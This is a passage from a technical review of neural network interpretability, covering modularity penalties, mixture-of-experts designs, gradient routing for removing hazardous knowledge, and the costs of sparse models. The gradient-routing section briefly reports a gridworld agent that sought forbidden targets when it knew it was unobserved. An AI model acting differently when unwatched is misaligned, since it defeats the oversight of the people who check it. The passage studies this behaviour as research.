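Neither paper gives a full table of scores before and after modular training, so the effect on accuracy is hard to state exactly. Golechha and colleagues report that performance on the image tasks stayed similar to the original when clusterability reached 0.99 on their earlier, unsquared measure. They trained the network normally for one epoch (a pass through the training data) and with the penalty for ten more. They also report that the modular CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate on every class. That would be remarkably high for a network with a single convolutional layer classifying new pictures, so the figure may describe pictures it had trained on. If so, it would not show how the penalty affected accuracy on new pictures.

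In GPT-2 Small, Golechha and colleagues increased the clusterability of individual MLP matrices until it stopped improving or performance began to fall. This shows how modular each matrix can become by itself, but not how much performance would fall if all of them were made modular together, since small errors in different layers can add up.

Gemma-1B, the largest model tested, performed worse after modular training. This conflicts with the paper's concluding statement that performance did not fall in the models and tasks studied. Gemma-1B is only one model, but the result fits the expectation in the 2024 paper that the trade-off would be harder for larger models and harder tasks. The strength of the penalty, λ, might also matter. It is given as 40 in the main text and 20 in the table of settings, although the researchers say their results were stable across a range of values.

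### Giving units a place in space

To use the clusterability penalty, researchers must choose the number and size of the clusters. Another approach gives every unit a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones, so groups can form wherever the task allows.

The idea comes partly from biology, where long nerve fibres take up space and use energy. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson ran computer simulations of evolution in which some networks were selected only for performance and others for both performance and low connection costs. The networks selected for both became much more modular. One of the tasks was to recognise patterns on the two halves of a small artificial retina. A network can process each half separately before combining the answers, so the task already had separate parts that modules could match.

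Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, applies a similar penalty to networks trained by gradient descent. The penalty is the size of each weight multiplied by the length of its connection, summed over all connections, $\sum d_{ij}|w_{ij}|$. The method also swaps the positions of units during training, because gradient descent alone can leave useful units in the wrong places.

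To see why, suppose a network has two independent tasks, to output the positive part of *x* and the positive part of *y*. Each layer has a left and a right position, a distance of 1 apart, and the layers are also a distance of 1 apart. The input *x* and its output are on the left, and *y* and its output are on the right. If training happens to use the right-hand hidden unit for *x* and the left-hand one for *y*, all four connections are diagonal and about 1.41 long. If every weight is 1, the penalty adds up to 5.66.

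Swapping the two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes all four connections vertical. The penalty falls to 4, and the picture shows two separate columns. Gradient descent alone would have difficulty reaching this arrangement because it would have to weaken working connections and build up replacements, and the network's errors could rise along the way.

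The method has succeeded mainly on small tasks, such as simple formulas, arithmetic and small classification problems, where a person can see the modules in a drawing of the network. Swapping units takes a lot of computation in larger networks. According to Golechha and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows with the number of units in a layer, the number of candidates for swapping and the number of layers. With 3,000 units per layer, 30 candidates and 12 layers, each round takes about a million comparisons. A drawing with thousands of units per layer would also be no easier to read than the weights.

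A length penalty also favours short connections whether or not they form modules. Two neighbouring units can belong to different modules, and a connection between them is penalised no more than an equally short one inside either module. If a task does not divide naturally, training will probably produce a network with mostly local connections and no clear boundaries.

### Modules for moving in two directions

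*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take. Its agents move around small grids in three tasks. In the first, the agent must reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The second extends this to a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. In the third, the agent must go to the correct one of two keys. It receives the coordinates of the other objects relative to itself and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the target, so its average reward equals its success rate.

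The network that chooses the actions has two hidden layers of 32 units. The researchers penalise its weights by

$$\lambda_{cc}\sum \ln\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the length of a connection and $\lambda_{cc}$ is the strength of the penalty. The constant $d_s$ controls how much length matters compared with the size of the weight. The layers are one unit apart and each is at most one unit wide, so lengths range only from 1 to about 1.41. If $d_s$ is 0.9, the range becomes 0.1 to 0.51, and the longest connections cost several times as much as the shortest.

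The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. When $d_{ij} - d_s$ is 1, the total penalty is 1.39 for two weights of size 1 and 1.10 for one weight of size 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

Soligo and colleagues follow Liu, Gan and Tegmark in periodically taking the units with the most total weight and swapping each into whichever position in its layer lowers the penalty most. They introduce the penalty gradually between 20 and 30 per cent of the way through the main training period. Afterwards they prune weakly connected units and weights below 1 per cent of the largest in their layer, then finetune the network without the penalty. Networks trained with both the distance weighting and the swapping were more modular than networks trained with only one of them.

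As the penalty increased, the networks separated into two modules, one connecting horizontal coordinates to the left and right actions and the other connecting vertical coordinates to the up and down actions. At high penalties, the modules in the two obstacle tasks became completely independent. In the key task, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, which the agent needs to move in either direction. This shared input is better evidence than complete separation would have been, because it shows that the penalty left a necessary connection in place.

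Success rates fell moderately as the modules became more separate, and Soligo and colleagues observed that the networks increasingly prioritised the goal over the obstacles. The geometry of the task may explain this. To approach a goal two squares to the right and one square down, the agent can choose its horizontal and vertical moves separately. But an obstacle one square to the right matters only if it is in the same row, and a module that receives only horizontal coordinates cannot tell whether it is in that row or three rows above. Fully separate modules can therefore guide the agent to the goal but are poorly suited to avoiding collisions. If this explanation is right, the penalty made the network easier to interpret partly by discouraging it from combining horizontal and vertical information, which it needed to avoid obstacles.

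### Finding the modules automatically

To avoid identifying modules by eye, Soligo and colleagues start with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that moves nodes between groups to raise *Q*, the modularity score from the previous section. The algorithm also determines the number of groups. It works poorly on these networks because the inputs connect to many units and the groups often span too few layers. The researchers therefore leave out the inputs at first, then attach each one to the group it connects to most strongly. Finally, they merge neighbouring groups as long as doing so increases the sum of two scores.

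One score, isolation, is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. A module with 9 units of weight inside and 1 crossing its boundary has an isolation of 0.9. Putting the whole network into one module would give a perfect score, so the researchers set the isolation of that division to zero. The other score compares the groups found from the weights with groups found from correlations between the units' activations. It is 1 if the two divisions are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

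Merging raised average isolation by 16.8 per cent and agreement with the activation groups by 33.7 per cent, compared with the standard algorithm. Initially leaving out the inputs raised isolation by another 2.4 per cent but lowered agreement by 1.6 per cent. The method merges groups to raise these scores, so the gains do not independently confirm that it has found the right modules. Agreement between weights and activations is also only limited evidence of a shared function, as with Hod and colleagues' clusters.

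Soligo and colleagues tested the modules' functions more directly by changing the weights of chosen modules before running the agent and observing its behaviour. They report that this confirmed the modules' roles in navigation. These roles are easy to check in a grid, where disrupting the horizontal module should mainly change the agent's left and right moves, and disrupting the vertical module its moves up and down. Success rates alone would not distinguish these cases, because the agent usually needs both kinds of move to reach the goal.

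## Assigning functions to modules in advance

When a penalty encourages modules to form during training, an analyst still has to find out afterwards what each module does. A designer can instead divide the network before training. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designer sets the boundaries between modules, but training determines what each one learns. In gradient routing, the designer also decides what each module learns, by controlling which weights each training example can change.

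### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, several smaller MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP in a layer. For each token, the layer works in three steps:

1. The router, a small learned matrix, multiplies the incoming activations *x* to give each expert a score, and the layer converts the scores into proportions that sum to one.
2. Only the *k* experts with the largest proportions run.
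3. The layer rescales those *k* proportions to sum to one and uses them as weights $w_e$ to combine the outputs $E_e(x)$ of the experts that ran:

$$y = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} w_e\,E_e(x)$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The proportions are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not computed for this token. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses at any one time, which is the main reason engineers build models this way.

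Nothing in this procedure rewards an expert for matching a human concept. Training adjusts the router and the experts to predict the next token, and any division of the text that helps will do. Engineers also usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts may receive nearly all the tokens and the rest learn little. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard penalty as

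$$\alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

where *N* is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of inputs sent to expert *e*, $P_e$ is that expert's average proportion, and α sets the strength. Suppose each token goes to one of four experts, and $P_e$ equals $f_e$. If all four are used equally, the penalty is α. If one expert handles only chemistry, which makes up 1 per cent of the text, and the others share the rest equally, the penalty is about 1.31α. Training therefore has a reason to send the chemistry expert other text too, and to split a very common subject among several experts.

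### Designs for interpretable experts

Some designs try to make the experts easier to interpret. Monet (Park et al., 2025) raises the number of experts to 262,144 per layer, so each has less to cover. Engineers can edit the model's abilities by choosing which experts are active. But an analyst has to label hundreds of thousands of small modules in each layer instead of a few large ones.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) presents MoE-X, whose router favours experts with more interpretable activations instead of selecting them on performance alone. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the routing takes sparsity into account, and the experts are wide and use ReLU, which makes many activations exactly zero. The SoLU experiments showed that sparse activations can make neurons with a single meaning more common but do not guarantee them.

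Chaudhari and colleagues studied ordinary experts in toy models that compress a list of independent features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A dense model had 20 dimensions for 100 features, while the mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure superposition, the researchers estimated the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e \bar{w}_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|^2}{m}$$

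Here *m* is the number of dimensions in each expert and $\bar{w}_e$ is the expert's average weight in the output. The matrix $W^e$ contains a direction for each feature, whose length is about one if the expert fully represents the feature and zero if the expert does not represent it. $\|W^e\|^2$ is therefore roughly the number of features in the expert, and a score above 1 means superposition.

The dense model scored highest, and the score fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, so dividing them this way limits how far superposition can spread. The dense model also reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed with more experts. One likely reason is that an input can contain features belonging to an expert that does not run.

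The formula may exaggerate the trend. If the weights $w_e$ sum to one on every input, their averages do too, and dividing by *k* then lowers the score of any model that runs several experts at once. The models with 4, 10 and 20 experts ran 1, 2 and 5 of them, so the 20-expert model would score a fifth as much as the 4-expert model even if their experts were equally crowded. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert model. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition, so the units in such an expert can still be polysemantic.

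Real language models also provide some evidence. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that try to detect a concept from a few neurons' activations. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often enough for near-perfect detection, while probes on dense models usually needed several. This suggests that individual neurons in experts can be easier to interpret than those in dense models. It does not show that a whole expert has one function, since the same expert can contain one interpretable neuron for French verbs and another for chemical formulas.

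### Routing the gradients

A designer can use labels on the training data to choose what a module learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on each example's label. If an example's mask is 0 for some region of the network, that example cannot change the weights there.

Take a network with one weight in each of two regions, *a* in region A and *b* in region B. On input *x* it predicts *ax* + *bx*, and the loss is half the squared error. Suppose *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, and an example from the chosen subject has *x* = 1 and a target of 1. Both regions take part in the forward pass, so the prediction is 0.5, and the gradient for each weight is −0.5. If the learning rate is 0.4 and we route the example to region B, the masks are $m_A = 0$ and $m_B = 1$, and the update is

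$$a \leftarrow 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.2, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.3 - 0.4 \times 1 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$$

Further training on the same example brings *b* to 0.8, which makes the prediction correct. If we then ablate region B, the prediction falls to 0.2, the amount region A contributed at the start. With ordinary training, the weights would end at 0.45 and 0.55, so ablating region B would leave a prediction of 0.45.

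Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to activations. In code, an activation *h* becomes

$$m\,h + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(h)$$

where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but lets no gradient pass back through it. The sum always equals *h*, so the mask has no effect on the forward pass.

### Separating representations

In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. To check the separation, they trained another decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for digits 0 to 4. For digits 0 to 4, it produced nearly the same picture every time.

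Routing alone was not enough. Training also included an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers and a penalty on correlations between the halves. In a version with a separate main decoder for each set of digits, the errors from the second half were 0.07 and 0.33 with the penalties, but 0.08 and 0.09 without them. This is because digits share strokes and curves, so an ordinary network trained only on the digits 5 to 9 could represent the digits 0 to 4 just as well. Controlling which examples train a region therefore does not prevent it from learning something useful for other examples.

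When they divided the classes of an image classifier in the same way, the halves again separated, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the L1 penalty, caused the fall.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed gradients for the single token "California" to one channel of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with this channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed there. Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California. The channel is unusually easy to interpret for a residual channel, but its meaning is broader than the token "California".

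### Removing a capability

Researchers can also use gradient routing to train a capability into a region and then delete the region. Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to continue stories that mention trees or forests. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers and routed words typical of these stories to the new neurons. For the most typical words, such as "tree", a negative mask also reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly finetuned the model on other stories.

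The deletion raised the loss on stories about trees, but the model also got worse at other stories, and this decline was larger when the researchers had routed more data. Preliminary measurements suggest that the reversed updates did more than teach the original neurons to avoid a few words, because the loss on the remaining words in stories about trees was also higher than in a model that had never seen such stories.

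A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the network had also come to depend on them. The increase was larger on virology only after the researchers had finetuned the model on web text and then retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. The loss was then still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text.

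The two-region example shows how such dependence can arise. Suppose region B contributes 0.3 on a general example with a target of 1. Region A then learns to supply only 0.7, and ablating region B leaves the prediction 0.3 too low. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevent this by setting the removable region to zero whenever the model trains on text labelled as general. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

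| Text | Regions used in the forward pass | Regions updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Both | Removable region only |
| Labelled as general | General region only | General region only |
| Unlabelled | Both | Both |

They also mask the gradients of weights instead of activations. In an MLP, an activation mask blocks the gradient before it reaches a neuron's incoming weights, but the outgoing weights have already received their gradients. Text on the subject to remove can therefore still change part of the general region. An activation mask also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers, because it blocks a path back to them.

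To test the method, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They compared this with filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of training. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

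The researchers express each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 per cent means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38 per cent less training computation. On biology, the penalty was 99 per cent with selective gradient masking and 95 or 96 per cent with the filters. The effects on other subjects differed much more:

| Method | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
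|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filtering | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% |

The negative values arise because the filtered models were trained with the same amount of computation on fewer subjects, and so on more text about general subjects. Gradient masking was slightly worse than ordinary training on general subjects and considerably worse on subjects close to biology.

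The default settings also kept the complete model from learning biology well. Its compute penalty on biology was 85 per cent even before ablation. Much of the high loss after ablation therefore reflects knowledge the model never acquired, rather than knowledge the researchers put in one place and then removed. With a larger region and looser masks, the penalty was 30 per cent before ablation and 88 per cent after it, so a designer can get a more capable module by accepting a less complete removal.

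### Missing and wrong labels

If someone could label every biology article correctly, filtering would often be simpler than routing. Routing is more useful when some labels are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the removable region that also help to predict similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on the unlabelled examples, so they do less to train the same features into the general region.

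In the two-region example, once routed training has brought *b* to 0.8, an unlabelled copy of the training example has an error of zero, so it changes neither weight. If the unlabelled copy came first, it would raise both weights equally and put half of the new knowledge in region A.

Absorption requires the forward pass on unlabelled text to use both regions. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which has a separate expert for each labelled subject. Unlabelled stories about trees went only to the general expert, which learned them like any other story. Deleting the tree expert therefore removed the model's ability to predict stories about trees only when every story had a label. When labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than DEMix or filtering.

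Shilov and colleagues tested how much the rest of a model learns from unlabelled text that should have been routed to the removable region. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and routed Spanish to that region, but left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second token count divided by the first, here about 0.7 per cent. By this definition, filtering has a leakage of 100 per cent. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny, and English and Spanish each have many words that the other lacks. Subjects that share most of their vocabulary may be harder to separate.

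A general article can also be mislabelled as biology. Filtering then discards the article, and routing stores what the model learns from it in the region that will be deleted, so the final model loses most of the article's value either way. When Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error, gradient masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did unless every Spanish story was labelled correctly, but it had a higher loss on English across most of the range of error rates.

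Cloud and colleagues also studied missing labels by training an agent that moves around a small grid towards one of two kinds of square, a diamond or a ghost. The researchers could check which kind it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance whether they would check. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when they could check and to go to nearby ghosts when they couldn't. With gradient routing, labelled episodes trained either a diamond expert or a ghost expert, and the researchers used only the diamond expert after training. With 5 per cent of episodes labelled, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

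### Abilities that both regions need

Better labels cannot separate two subjects that depend on the same ability. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced GRAM, which adds a small MLP module for each chosen subject beside the main MLP in every layer. There is no learned router. Text on a subject activates and trains its module, and an engineer later includes or omits the module with a switch $m_i$:

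$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

The main MLP is always on. Training on text about a chosen subject also updates the main network with some probability, which was 0.3 in the first experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but leaves more of that ability outside the module.

Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories, with modules for four of 48 topics. They report a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. With only one module on, the ratio averaged 0.95 on that module's topic and 0.94 on the 44 general topics. With the deadline module off, the ratio on stories about a deadline was still 0.61. Separate models trained without these stories reached 0.65 on them, so the 0.61 doesn't mean that the module failed to isolate what it learned. Most of what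 a model needs to continue a story about a deadline, such as grammar and ordinary plots, comes from other stories, and no method can remove it without making the model worse at those stories too.

In larger experiments, on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, GRAM closely matched filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, removing an ability weakened it more, while the other abilities still declined only slightly. But Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on GRAM, warns that nobody has tested it at the scale of the largest models, that the experiments measured next-token prediction rather than performance on practical tasks, and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

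### What crosses the boundary

Switching off a module stops its weights from acting, but related knowledge may exist elsewhere in the network. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) adds private experts to an existing model and guarantees that they do not run for unauthorised users. It notes that this guarantee does not cover abilities already in the public weights or information that passes through shared attention or the residual stream.

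*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes a method that tries to move existing knowledge into removable experts. Text on a hazardous subject trains only those experts, while general text trains the original experts and is never routed to the removable ones. Hazardous knowledge in the original experts is expected to decay once training no longer reinforces it. But attention, the embeddings and the experts that run on every token stay frozen during this training, so anything they contributed to the hazardous ability remains.

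Finetuning can reveal whether knowledge remains after ablation. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 350 steps of training on biology to match an ordinary model. This was as many as the strictly filtered model needed, and seven times as many as a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training. They also compared their model with filtered models that had been trained less and were about as good at general subjects. At first it relearned biology faster than the model with only biology filtered out, though the two later converged. They take the early difference as a sign that ablation removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

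### Removable but not readable

Even a module that can be removed cleanly can be as hard to interpret as any other dense network. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters. An engineer can remove the virology module by turning off one switch per layer, but explaining how the model answers a virology question still requires explaining all those weights. Routing limits which examples train the weights, but it doesn't encourage sparse connections or neurons with a single meaning. Putting a whole subject into a small region might increase superposition, because many facts have to share few neurons.

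Ablation shows only that the rest of the network performs badly without the module. The module performs the task together with the general network, reading features that the general network computes and adding its results to a stream that later general layers read. In the two-region example, *b* learned 0.8 because *a* already supplied 0.2, so an analyst has to know about the 0.2 to understand the 0.8. A real virology module may similarly store corrections to the main MLP's predictions, and an analyst couldn't understand those corrections by studying the module alone.

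Cloud and colleagues argue that controlling a few safety-critical properties, such as where hazardous knowledge is stored, might be enough for significant guarantees, so they do not aim for complete understanding. They suggest that routing many concepts to separate neurons could make a network transparent, as routing "California" partly did for one channel, but they expect simple attempts to greatly raise the training loss. Someone would also have to name every concept beforehand.

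A routed region mainly helps an analyst by narrowing the search. A circuit for a virology question will probably include part of the virology module, so an extraction method can start there. A designer could also make that part easier to read by limiting the number of connections inside the module and between it and the rest of the network. The experiment with digits modestly supports combining routing with sparsity, since routing separated the digits only when a penalty also kept the activations small.

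## What sparsity and modularity cost

Training a network to be sparse or modular can make it perform worse than an ordinary network of the same size, increase the computation it needs to reach the same performance, or prevent it from learning some things at all. One of these drawbacks can occur without the others. For example, a mixture-of-experts model usually performs worse than a dense model with the same number of weights, but it needs less computation to reach a given performance because most of its experts don't run. The modularity penalties and designed modules in the last two sections mainly reduce accuracy somewhat. Restricting a network to very few nonzero weights is a much greater handicap, mostly because of the extra computation it requires.

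### The capability–interpretability frontier

Gao and colleagues compare their models on pretraining loss, a proxy for capability, and circuit size, a proxy for interpretability. Lower is better on both. Circuit size is the number of edges in the smallest circuit they can find that reaches the target loss of 0.15 on a task, averaged over the 20 tasks. The average is a geometric mean, so one huge circuit can't dominate it. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges average 100, while their arithmetic mean is 505. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures.

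Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights both shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss.

The wider model has no more connections, but it has more places to put them. A narrow network is a special case of a wide one in which the extra units are unconnected, so the wide network can compute everything the narrow one can. If $N$ is the number of positions where a weight could go and $L_0$ the number of nonzero weights, the choice of positions can store about

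$$L_0\left(\log_2\frac{N}{L_0} + 1.44\right)\ \text{bits}$$

Specifying which positions hold a million nonzero weights takes 8.1 million bits if there are 100 million positions and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. The network with a billion positions is wider, so it has fewer connections per unit, which makes each unit easier to trace.

More training text lowered the pretraining loss, but Gao and colleagues found that it generally made the extracted circuits larger.

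So far, there is little evidence that sparse models are unable to learn particular things. Gao and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens and found that largely the same tokens were hard for dense and sparse models. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But these were small models trained on Python code, so the comparison can't reveal a limit that affects only harder abilities.

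### Small losses on image benchmarks

Studies of pruning and modular training often report almost no drop in accuracy, but many use image classifiers with only ten classes. Accuracy also depends only on which class gets the highest score. If a classifier's probability for the right class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its answer stays the same, although its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The same change would matter in a language model, which usually samples tokens according to their probabilities.

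A network that recognises ten kinds of picture may also have far more weights than it needs. Language models keep improving as they grow, so they have fewer weights they can do without, and even a small increase in loss takes a lot of extra computation to undo. Suppose loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computation used in training. Making up for a loss that is 5 per cent too high would then take about 2.7 times as much computation. Pruning also does more harm on harder image tasks. The DeiT-III model finetuned on labels lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy after 90 per cent pruning on a task with a thousand classes.

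### Beyond tens of millions of weights

Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, nearly all of them nonzero.

One reason may be that widening a sparse layer adds weight positions faster than it adds nonzero weights. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, and each unit has ten connections. It has 10,000 nonzero weights in a million positions. Getting ten times as many nonzero weights without giving any unit more connections requires 10,000 units. If the number of inputs also grows tenfold, the layer has 100 million positions. The number of positions therefore grows with the square of the number of nonzero weights if the engineer adds width rather than layers.

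Larger models may also be harder to explain for reasons unrelated to the number of positions. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in capable models to involve extremely large circuits, which people might need AI systems to read. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. A sparsely trained model would then either be unable to do those tasks or do them in ways that can't be explained briefly.

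### Why zeros save so little time

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable capability. A rough calculation shows how such a range could arise. Suppose a sparse model has 10 billion weights, of which only 10 million are nonzero, and the hardware processes zeros like any other number. Running it then takes as much computation as running a dense model with 10 billion weights. That is 1,000 times more than necessary if a dense model with 10 million weights would perform as well, and 100 times more if matching it would take a dense model with 100 million.

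Graphics processors can't skip individual zeros efficiently, because their speed comes from multiplying matrices in large blocks. They copy a whole block of neighbouring numbers from memory and multiply it in one operation. A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the block contains about 33 of them, and the chance that it contains none is practically zero, so the processor can't skip whole blocks either.

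A GPU can skip individual zeros only by using slower hardware. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the parts built for multiplying blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose parts. Based on these speeds alone, the general-purpose parts should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. But fetching scattered numbers also takes time, and Gao and colleagues found an advantage only when fewer than 1 per cent were nonzero. The chips also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It at best doubles the speed, and the measured gain was generally smaller.

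Training also involves dense work. The model starts out fully dense, and the program computes gradients and keeps AdamW's two running averages for every weight, including those set to zero.

### What better software could recover

Gao and colleagues think they could reduce much of this waste, for example by approximating the choice of surviving weights or spreading it over many steps. Finding the largest values took a significant share of the time, and searching for a cut-off value was much faster than sorting. In some experiments, tightening the limit within the first few steps led to a similar final loss. Keeping running averages for only the most important weights, another possible saving, made the models train noticeably worse. Many neurons also go dead during training, and a better way to restart them would make more use of the same computation.

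Better software can't remove the whole gap. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks with scattered zeros are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They therefore consider it infeasible to use their method to train an interpretable frontier model or to interpret an existing one completely.

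The hardware argument applies only to scattered zeros. If the zeros fill whole blocks, a processor can skip them, as it skips the inactive experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Gao and colleagues are interested in mixture-of-experts models with sparse weights inside each expert. Modularity could save computation in the same way if the connections between modules were exactly zero. The modularity penalties described earlier usually leave those connections small but nonzero, so these penalties don't save computation.

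### Analysing a dense model afterwards

The main alternative is to leave the model dense and train a second, simpler model to explain it. The original model keeps its performance and speed, and the extra computation goes into the analysis.

The sparse autoencoder, mentioned earlier, is the best-known tool of this kind. It turns a layer's activations *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

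$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, which favours reconstructing $x$ accurately from few active features. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature.

This lets an analyst describe the activations, but it does not explain how the network computes them. The weights between one layer's features and the next layer's are still dense. The copy $\hat{x}$ is also imperfect, and the features do not explain the error $x - \hat{x}$. According to Gao and colleagues, circuits built from such features can need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

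The penalty can also distort the features. If every passage about dogs is also about animals, the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by building "animal" into the dog feature. The animal feature then stays off in passages about dogs, so its label is wrong there. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called absorption, along with dead features, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and steering models.

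A list of features can also omit how they are arranged. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Lee Sharkey, gives the days of the week as an example. In some networks, the directions that represent the days lie in one plane, and a rotation turns each day into the next. An autoencoder might find seven separate features but not capture the rotation that relates them.

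A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. This makes connections between features easier to define. If feature *i* writes in direction $d_i$ and feature *j* in a later layer reads along $e_j$, the direct connection between them has strength $e_j \cdot d_i$ for every input.

However, many of these connections are misleading, because feature directions overlap and $e_j \cdot d_i$ can therefore be large for two features that never occur in the same text. For this reason, researchers usually compute the contributions separately for each prompt. Gao and colleagues say this method has produced circuits for various behaviours in production models but does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. An explanation of one prompt is also narrower than a circuit of the kind Gao and colleagues find, which applies to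 every prompt in a task.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. In January 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes all the weights of a network, θ, as a sum of components:

$$\theta \approx P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains the components so that the output stays the same. It also pushes each component to be simple. The components don't have to correspond to units or layers.

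For a small example, take a dense matrix and split it in two:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the right-hand piece outputs zero, so we can ablate it without changing the output. On (1, −1), we can ablate the left-hand piece instead. If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, the matrix performs two separate computations, although both use all four weights. If it also receives (1, 0), both pieces are active and the split is less useful.

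In the original method every component is as large as the whole network, so 100 components take about 100 times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced this cost in June 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each matrix into pieces as simple as the two above. A small trained function gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the piece by

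$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

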